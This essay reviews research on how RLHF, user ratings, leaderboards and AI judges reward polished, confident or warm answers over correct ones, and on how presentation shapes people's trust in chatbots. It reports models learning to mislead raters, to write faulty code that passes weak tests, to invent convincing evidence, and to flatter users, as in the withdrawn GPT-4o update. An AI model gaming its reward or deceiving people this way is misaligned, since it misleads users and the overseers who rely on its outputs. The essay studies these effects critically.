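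Learning that somebody used AI lowers people's trust in them. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, University of Arizona). Trust fell by 16 per cent among students who learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and by 20 per cent among clients of graphic designers who disclosed using it. Saying that AI had only proofread the text, or that a person had checked it, did not prevent the fall. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

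Employers who mark down applicants for disclosing AI use are punishing them for being honest. An applicant who thinks nobody will find out does better to say nothing, so these employers will end up favouring applicants who hide their use of AI along with those who don't use it.

Disclosing AI use doesn't always reduce trust. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants trusted a research abstract more when they were told that AI had helped with it. Without disclosure, they were often suspicious of abstracts that people had written alone. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only some kinds of disclosure reduce trust in news articles. The effect may depend on what readers think the AI did. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers saw value in using AI to gather information, but doubted an author's diligence and expertise when AI's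 role seemed too large. That distinction makes sense if readers want to know how much the author understands, since a person can know a subject well and still need help with her English.

When AI use isn't disclosed, readers have to guess, and some now treat polish as a sign of AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which people who often used language models took perfect grammar as evidence that a machine had written an article. In the book reviews that the paper itself analyzed, reviewers instead cited bad grammar and poor editing as evidence of AI. Some of those books may have come from older or cheaper models. An author can't easily prove that she wrote her own book, and readers may now take either clean or careless prose as a sign that she didn't.

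University admissions staff seem to be somewhat better than chance at guessing whether an essay was written by AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) compared their judgements with the results from GPTZero, a program that detects AI text but makes mistakes. The program's results matched about 70 per cent of their "human" judgements and 68 per cent of their "AI" ones. Staff gave lower scores to the essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the writing. If the program was right, roughly three in ten of those suspected essays were the applicants' own work.

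Once readers reward writing that seems human, writers have a reason to make their work seem human too. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), writers with access to a chatbot wrote short opinion pieces about remote work, and the researchers told half of them that an AI detector would check their work. Judges then read pairs of pieces, one from each group, and chose the one they thought a person had written. They chose the warned writer's piece in 54 per cent of 1,999 comparisons. The warned writers may have used the chatbot less or disguised its help better. The advantage is small, but it came from a single warning, and people whose jobs or university places depended on seeming human would probably try harder.

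## How do the training and testing of AI systems reward answers that look good?

The writers who tried to pass as human had heard only one warning about a detector, whereas a language model in training gets a score for each answer it writes. If the scores come from people who can't check the answers, the training works like the clinic's speaking course, but with thousands of lessons.

### How raters' choices become a reward

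Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. In the first, raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they think is better. For example, one answer to a question about back pain might set out its points under headings, while the other makes the same points in a plain paragraph.

The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer a number, r, meant to reflect how much raters would like it. The usual version assumes that

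P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 point gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 points gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters choose the neat answer over the equally accurate plain one 73 per cent of the time, the neat one ends up about 1 point ahead, even though nobody decided to reward headings.

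In the last step, the language model answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the software changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from its earlier behaviour (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). The penalty limits how much the model can change to raise its score, but it applies to changes that improve answers as well as to changes that only make them look better.

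Developers use a reward model to predict human ratings, which are too expensive to collect for every answer. Its score can be wrong if raters misjudge an answer or if the model predicts their ratings wrongly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the second kind of error is often easy to spot. For example, researchers who rewarded a model for summaries that scored well on an automatic measure got barely readable text. But an answer that exploits raters' mistakes also looks good to the developer, who may not notice anything wrong.

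### What polish alone can earn

As an invented example, suppose raters approve 90 per cent of correct answers, 45 per cent of plain wrong ones and 70 per cent of polished wrong ones. A model answers half of the questions correctly and gives plain wrong answers to the rest. If training only teaches it to polish those wrong answers, its approval rate rises from 67.5 to 80 per cent, but it still gets half of the questions wrong.

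| | Wrong answers are plain | Wrong answers are polished |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Answers that raters approve | 67.5% | 80% |
| Approved answers that are correct | 67% | 56% |
| Approval gained by correcting a wrong answer | 45 points | 20 points |

A developer who looks only at approval sees a 12.5-point improvement. To improve as much with plain wrong answers, the model would have to get 78 per cent of the questions right.

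On the half of the questions where the model can find the right answer, accuracy still raises the score more than polish does, so RLHF can make a model more accurate. On the other half, only polish can raise the score. Polish also cuts the reward for correcting a mistake by more than half, so training would push the model less strongly toward the right answers if it later became able to find them.

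### Testing raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested for this effect with real raters. They used two language models that are small by today's standards, each with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs.

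For the questions, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. For the programs, the reward depended only on passing the two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that raters mostly judged programs by writing a couple of simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had 3 minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had 10 minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

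| | Questions, reward from similar arguments | Questions, reward from general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions does not explain why raters accepted more wrong answers. A rater guessing between two possible answers would be wrong half the time. In the first case, raters who read the trained model's arguments were wrong more often than that.

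Raters who judged programs put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's work. They spent slightly longer on it (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correctness during training, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

On the questions, the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing than before, but its faulty programs were harder to read. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. RLHF rewards whatever work raters accept, even when it isn't clear or fluent, and they accepted faulty code partly because it was hard to read.

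### Was the experiment realistic?

The time limits probably made the raters easier to mislead. Few people can read a 5,000-token passage carefully in three minutes, and raters were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time even before training. But Wen and colleagues note that companies also use feedback from anonymous visitors who may spend only about a minute on a comparison, so the study's limits were generous by that standard. They did not test more or less able raters.

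A more serious objection is that the models often lacked the text they needed to answer the questions. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code for the questions and found that it had cut each passage to about 482 tokens during training. They estimate that this left too little information to answer 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible.

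Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and some smaller changes, such as letting the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the new model but went back to the incomplete passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only the set-up with general preferences and did not use human raters. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect there.

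*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's group. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford anything else. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

The reply makes the set-up easier to understand but doesn't make it typical. In terms of the invented figures, Wen and colleagues' model could find hardly any of the right answers, so training could improve little except its persuasiveness. Their results show that such training can produce answers that mislead real people, but they give little evidence of how often ordinary training does this. The repeat with full passages suggests that the same kind of reward can improve accuracy when the model has the information it needs.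 A larger model would find more of the right answers, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot, so it isn't clear how the effect changes with size.

Some evidence suggests that RLHF also changes how models mislead people. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), people made decisions after talking to an AI assistant in a marketplace task. Before RLHF, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) harmed those decisions about equally. After RLHF, paltering became more harmful, while vague "weasel words" misled people less. A rater who checks an answer sentence by sentence won't catch paltering, because each sentence is true.

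### Rewarding the look of a legal answer

Wen and colleagues cite an earlier finding, from a 2023 paper by Tom Hosking and two colleagues, that raters approve flawed answers that sound assertive. In the same year, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A language model trained to score highly on that reward model wrote longer answers of lower quality.

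The 2022 paper on over-optimisation by Leo Gao and colleagues, which used answer length as an example, also describes a typical pattern. As training moves a model away from its starting point, the quality of its answers first rises with the reward model's score, then peaks and falls while the score keeps rising. The early gains are plausible because a model with obvious faults can raise its score by losing them. Later, changing the style of its answers may be the easiest way left to raise the score.

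In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, but not for answering correctly. The average answer grew from 107 to 193 words, and the average number of legal terms per answer rose from about 0.1 to about 1. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

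Most of this fall happened because the model stopped giving answers. Before training, 90 per cent of its responses contained a "yes" or "no" in the required form, and afterwards only 11 per cent did. It got 66 per cent of the roughly 35 questions it still answered right, compared with 56 per cent before training. However, in a smaller test during the training run, it answered only five questions and got one right, so these results don't show whether its legal ability had changed.

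Sahoo and Shenk caution that a technical limit may explain much of the result. Responses could be no longer than 256 tokens, and the model had to put its answer at the end. The reward for length kept growing up to about 308 words, too many to fit within the limit. As the model wrote more, the software cut off its last line. The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, or it may have run out of space. Testing it again with a higher limit would help settle this, but they have not done so yet.

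Either way, the reward never fell when the answer disappeared. The experiment shows what can happen when a score covers only the surface of a good answer. It doesn't show what ordinary legal training does, because no serious developer would leave correctness out of the score on purpose. The experiment also shows that a superficial check can miss fabricated content. In the smaller test, every case name the researchers extracted from the trained model's responses had a plausible form, so only a search of a case database could show whether the cases existed.

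### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Users' approval can distort a widely used product too. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

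OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of rewards, including some for correctness and safety. For this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but users may also press thumbs-up because the model agreed with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

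OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release. Results looked good in its standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped to cause the problem. Such ratings can't distinguish a model that users like because it is helpful from one they like because it flatters them.

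This account comes from OpenAI, the company that made the mistake, which did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the new reward. The account is still useful evidence because it describes a working product trained with a mixture of rewards, unlike the small models in the legal and question-answering experiments. Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the findings of Wen's group, accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in practice, but they think feedback from paid raters is importantly different.

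### Rankings by popular vote

Users' preferences also determine models' public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a question, reads two models' answers and votes for the better one. Statistical software turns the votes into a score for each model, using the same formula that reward models use. Companies use these rankings to evaluate and advertise their products, so developers have a commercial reason to build models whose answers win votes.

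In 2024 the site's operators began to adjust the rankings for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. The method is a regression that adds a term for each feature to the formula. With length as the only feature, it becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + b × d)

Here, s is a model's adjusted score, d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and b is the advantage that goes with extra length. The software estimates the scores and b together from the votes. It can separate the scores from b because the same model writes long answers to some questions and short ones to others.

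Suppose A beats B in 60 per cent of votes, A's answers are always one unit longer than B's, and b is 0.25 (these figures are invented). A win rate of 60 per cent corresponds to a total difference of about 0.41 inside the brackets. Length accounts for 0.25 of this, which leaves 0.16, so we would expect A to win only 54 per cent of votes if the answers were equally long.

The adjustment reduces the reward for padding, but also for useful detail. If A's answers are longer because they mention side effects that B leaves out, A loses credit it deserves. The adjustment also doesn't correct for features that nobody measures, such as a confident tone, and developers may put more effort into those once length no longer improves rankings. Most importantly, an adjusted ranking still depends on voters. If they can't see that two equally long answers differ in accuracy, correcting for style won't reveal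 the difference.

### AI systems as judges

Developers also use language models as judges, because they are cheaper and faster than people. A model may compare answers to provide the reward in training, or grade another model's answers in a test. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained on another model's judgments inherits its judge's blind spots and preferences about language. They say that training on human or AI preferences can exaggerate habits such as long-windedness, excessive politeness and showy formatting.

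In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and the automatic measures used in testing do much the same job and are open to the same misleading cues. He used several language models to judge whether the content of 7,793 summaries came from the original articles. They agreed with human judgements roughly 70 to 74 per cent of the time, less often than a smaller model trained specifically for this task.

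Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed on 89 per cent of the summaries, while human raters in the original study agreed on 73 per cent. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models relied on similar features. If so, a second AI judge may share the first one's mistakes, and a developer who sees the two agree may put too much trust in the verdict.

This experiment did not test whether polish was one of the features the judges shared. A direct test would show each judge a plain and a polished version of the same wrong answer and compare the scores. It should also include correct answers, because a judge that rewards polish equally in correct and wrong answers may still rank a correct answer above a wrong one. As in the invented example, the damage depends on how much the judge rewards polish compared with being right.

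### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A developer can avoid judgements of style by asking questions with known answers and counting how many the model gets right. This removes the reward for headings and a pleasant tone, but it rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking a difficult exam. If blank and wrong answers both score zero, a student should never leave a blank, however little she knows.

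The tendency to make things up starts before any of this grading, so raters who like confident answers are not its only cause. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling this way because the same patterns recur, but somebody's birthday follows no pattern. In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues prove a result for a simplified case. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model after this first stage should be expected to invent at least about 20 per cent of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

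Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly.

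Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, which some human exams already use, and want the question itself to state it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers. This is more than 0 when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, which cancels and leaves p > t. So answering pays only when the chance of being right is greater than t.

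If the examiner sets t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60 per cent likely to be right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should decline. At 80 per cent, it would gain 0.2 points on average. With t at 0, wrong answers lose no points, so a guess can only raise the score, as in ordinary grading. The right value of t depends on the stakes, since a wrong guess about a lift's load limit can do more harm than one about an acronym.

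The researchers tested how this would change a developer's decisions by trying a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model attempted a question twice and declined to answer if the attempts disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the method. When the questions stated a penalty, the method improved all four models' scores.

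In the same experiment, the models declined more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not as often as an ideal guesser would have. Without the extra check, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question.

The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't show how much test scores influence the way developers build models. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored slightly worse than o4-mini on this measure. A model might also learn to hold back when a question states a penalty for wrong answers, but still guess when a user asks about a drug without mentioning a penalty. A developer would have to test for that separately.

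### Overconfidence in their own answers

A model's guess does less harm if it comes with an indication of how uncertain it is. The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot seems to make models worse at indicating this, at least by the usual measures. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families before and after this training. The models answered multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and the researchers measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the four options.

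The finished chatbots were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than the original models. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 6 points to 22. Most of the change came from the training and a smaller part from the chat format. For the smaller version of Gemma 3, the gap grew from 6 points to 42.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed the chatbots a question with an answer, presented as either the chatbot's own or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The chatbots were more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the answer as the user's brought confidence closer to accuracy.

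That improvement is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers tried all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that made an overconfident chatbot less sure would probably have helped. The chatbots also had not chosen most of the answers attributed to them. Still, an answer's chance of being right should not have depended on who seemed to have given it.

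Comparing the models before and after training can't show how much of their overconfidence comes from human raters, because the training also includes learning from example answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. A language model trained to earn high scores from such a reward model would learn to express more confidence than its knowledge supports. The six models had at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may differ for the largest commercial systems.

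### Where a program can check the answer

The pressure to look good is weaker where software can check the result. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run a model's code on a set of tests. If the check is complete, all correct answers pass and no others do, so polishing a wrong answer in the invented example would gain nothing instead of 25 points of approval. Developers now train models this way on a large scale in mathematics and programming.

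Models can game an incomplete check much as they can game a rater. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests, and the trained model wrote faulty programs that passed simple tests. In one example, its program passed every test that the raters wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58 per cent of the full set. Training did improve correctness when the reward required a program to pass the full set. Wang and colleagues add that a model checked only on its final answer can earn full marks for a lucky guess with a made-up explanation.

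Advice to a patient with back pain is much harder to score. No program can determine at the time whether surgery will help her, so a developer has to rely on ratings from people or other models. Software can still check some parts of the advice, such as whether a trial it cites exists and reported that six in ten patients recovered after surgery.

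## Do fluency, warmth and length raise trust in AI answers?

The patient with back pain may also ask a chatbot whether she needs surgery. If its developer trained it on people's ratings, the reply will probably be smooth and friendly, and it may be longer than necessary. This matters to her if these features make her trust the answer more than she would trust the same answer in plain words.

### Separating presentation from accuracy

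To test whether fluency, warmth or length raises trust in AI answers, an experimenter has to change the wording, keep the facts the same and randomly assign people to versions. Comparing the chatbots people already use isn't enough, because newer models tend both to write better and to get more questions right than older ones. Users who trust the more fluent chatbot may be responding to its record of accuracy.

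The simplest experiment of this kind presents one false claim in two styles. If more people believe the friendlier version, the style must be the cause. But the experimenter won't know whether the friendlier style also makes people believe true claims, which would often be a good thing. To learn that, she needs correct and wrong answers in both styles. Suppose she gets these results (the figures are invented):

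| | Flat wording | Warm wording |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who accept a correct answer | 70% | 80% |
| Readers who accept a wrong answer | 40% | 50% |

Here warmth makes people 10 points more likely to accept any answer, correct or wrong, so they still accept correct answers 30 points more often than wrong ones. If warmth had raised acceptance of only the wrong answers, it would have made errors harder to notice, which is a different and more worrying effect.

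### Fluent errors and curt facts

In a 2026 study, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands varied how fluent a chatbot's language was and whether it made false statements. The users had all passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings*, so they had a fair chance of noticing mistakes about it. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, they rated an eloquent chatbot that gave false information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct information.

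The equal ratings suggest that fluency can make up for errors, even among readers who know the subject. They don't mean that readers ignored accuracy, because the two systems differ in both style and accuracy. If false statements lowered a rating by one point and fluency raised it by one point, the two effects would cancel out, and a system that was both fluent and correct would still get the best rating. A patient reading about spinal discs would probably notice fewer of the errors, so errors would lower the chatbot's rating less, while fluency would still raise it.

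### A conversational health chatbot

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the patient's situation. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

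Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the claim was absurd. Liao and Sundar think this happened because the style weakened a common prejudice that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Sundar adds that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question. In this experiment that impression was false, since the questions came from a list.

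A higher credibility rating doesn't necessarily mean that people believed the claim. Someone who moves from "certainly false" to "probably false" trusts the claim more but still won't replace chemotherapy with ginger. Since every answer was false, the experiment also can't show whether a conversational style would have increased trust in correct answers just as much.

The experiment also tested whether a chance to check the answer would reduce misplaced trust. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that let them check whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them could ignore the button, while others had to click it before continuing. The rest had no way to check. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it.

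People who chose to check may already have been more doubtful, so their lower trust may not be entirely due to the button. The compulsory button is a fairer test because everyone had to click it, whether or not they doubted the answer. But all the answers they checked were false, so a tool that made people suspicious of everything would have looked as successful as one that helped them find errors.

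### Warmth

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) also included correct answers in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Each participant saw three correct answers and three wrong ones. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, and the wrong one was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Participants could question the chatbot further or look anywhere else on the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

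Half of the chatbots were neutral and half were warm. To keep the facts the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers with emojis and emotional language. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!" and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. These additions made the warm answers slightly longer but contained no information about the question.

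Yazan and colleagues estimate that when the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that users would choose its answer, after adjusting for differences such as how familiar they found the topic. A user with an even chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have a 67 per cent chance of agreeing with the warm one, though the data are compatible with anything from about 52 to 80 per cent.

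The paper emphasises this effect on wrong answers, which was statistically significant (p = .030), while the effect on correct answers just missed the usual threshold (p = .057). But the two estimates are almost the same size, at 0.72 and 0.66 on a logarithmic scale. The results therefore look like those in the invented table, with warmth making people more willing to agree whether or not the chatbot was right. Across all the answers together, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = .077), so even the general effect needs confirmation.

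Warmth also had no significant effect on whether participants answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the mosquito could still pick another wrong animal.

The study found no sign that a warm chatbot discouraged people from checking its answers. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools on all six questions and 63 did so on none. People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot's answer was correct made no significant difference to whether participants checked it.

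Other research on warmth is mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, and a 2025 study in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. Their own comparison may understate the effect, because people already found the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating it 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

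### Longer explanations

Dr Allen seems to know more than Dr Brook partly because she says more. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested whether length has a similar effect for AI. They showed people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the explanations the models normally give. Longer explanations made people even more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

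Length, like fluency, is probably weaker evidence of knowledge in a language model than in a person, because a model can write three paragraphs supporting almost any answer. The length may depend more on the model's training or the user's instructions than on its knowledge of the subject.

The content of an explanation could still help users judge the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems too hard for most of their participants to solve. The participants, who had all finished secondary school, saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI model had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

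The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it had produced while working towards an answer, and a third saw a summary of that text. The last two groups saw explanations written afterwards, which argued for the answer in one group and gave arguments on both sides in the other.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
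|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people a reasoning trace raised their acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points compared with showing no explanation, but did not raise their acceptance of wrong ones. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that both kinds of explanation make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

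The researchers' main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47 per cent among people who saw no explanation and between 41 and 44 per cent in the other groups, so every kind of explanation helped a little on this measure.

The study is also too small to settle the matter. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, and probably more because each person made several of the judgements. Chance could easily explain the 4-point rise in wrong answers accepted when people saw a one-sided argument. It could also explain the 7-point drop when they saw arguments on both sides, the approach the researchers recommend.

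When participants said that a reasoning trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent when they said it hadn't helped. Yet their judgements were right less often when they found the trace helpful (56 per cent against 67). This resembles Nguyen's worry that a feeling of clarity makes people stop looking for errors. But participants rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

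Other experiments have found more direct evidence that explanations mislead. In a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether they were right or wrong.

### Confidence that nobody stated

A chatbot can seem confident without saying how sure it is. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and University College London found that people infer an AI system's confidence from its speed and apparent ability.

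Speed is a sensible cue to a person's confidence, because people usually take longer over questions they find hard. A chatbot's delay also depends on how much text it writes and how busy the company's computers are. Some models can spend more time working through a problem before they answer, which often makes them more accurate. A user who treats a quick reply as confident may therefore put more trust in the less careful answer.

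Apparent competence could link this research to the experiments on fluency. If fluent writing makes a chatbot seem competent, and seeming competent makes it seem confident, users may perceive confidence that the chatbot never expressed. To test this, an experiment would need to vary fluency and ask users how confident they think the chatbot is.

### When people trust a machine less

These findings don't show that people generally trust AI more than human experts. In a German experiment published in 2026, 1,059 people read the same accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some thought it came from a chatbot called ChatAI, and others thought it came from a scientist. Participants rated the scientist as more objective and more trustworthy. The researchers had predicted that people would trust the chatbot more because they would think it more objective.

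On a seven-point scale, trustworthiness averaged 5.6 for the scientist and 5.1 for the chatbot, a difference of about half a standard deviation. A randomly chosen rating of the scientist would be higher than one of the chatbot about 64 per cent of the time. The gap in how credible people found the information was smaller, about a third of a standard deviation. The chatbot still scored well above the middle of both scales, although most participants had negative or undecided attitudes towards chatbots.

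Earlier research also found that people can judge algorithms too harshly. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". In 2019, by contrast, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported experiments in which people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

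These experiments changed who seemed to be giving the advice, while those on fluency and warmth changed how it sounded. A patient may trust Dr Brook more than any chatbot and still trust a friendly chatbot more than a blunt one. The German experiment also varied the format, and it found both kinds of effect. Some participants watched the text appear gradually as a chat, with signs that somebody was typing, while others saw it all at once under headings. The chat format made both the scientist and the chatbot seem more objective and trustworthy. The researchers estimated that it raised perceived objectivity about as much as presenting the source as a scientist did.

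Algorithm aversion may also protect chatbot users less than it first appears to. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw how wrong each forecast was, but a patient who gets a fluent false answer about her back may never find out that it was false. Even when people notice an error, a human manner may soften their reaction. In an online experiment on customer service, people were more satisfied with a chatbot that seemed more human, and made-up information lowered their satisfaction less when the chatbot seemed more human.

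### How large the effects are

The experiments measured different things, so the sizes of their effects are hard to compare. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, accepting an answer in a quiz is closer to reliance than rating it as credible is. But neither shows what a patient would decide about an operation.

In Yazan and colleagues' study, when the chatbot was wrong, warmth was associated with about the same increase in agreement as a difference of one standard deviation in how much users trusted chatbots in general. Users agreed less when they thought the question was harder for the chatbot, and a difference of one standard deviation in that rating had more than twice as strong an association as warmth did. If these figures are right, users' own view of what the chatbot can do matters more than its wording. However, participants rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called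 a question hard because they had already rejected the chatbot's answer.

In the experiments that included both correct and wrong answers, there is little evidence that presentation specifically makes errors harder to spot. Warmth seems to have made people more willing to agree in general, and the explanations in Palod and colleagues' study mainly increased acceptance of correct answers. In the Radboud study, people could have rated fluent answers higher in general.

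A general increase in agreement can help or harm users, depending on how often the chatbot is right. In the invented table, warmth made readers 10 points more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. Count a judgement as right when a reader accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one:

| Chatbot's accuracy | Right judgements, flat wording | Right judgements, warm wording |
|---|---|---|
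| 90% | 69% | 77% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 20% | 62% | 56% |

When a chatbot is accurate, warmth helps by persuading people to accept good advice they would otherwise have doubted. Yazan's and Palod's groups made half of the answers wrong, and Liao and Sundar made all of them wrong, so that errors would be common enough to study. Current chatbots are right far more often than that on many ordinary questions, so most of the experiments can't show how much harm a persuasive style does in everyday use.

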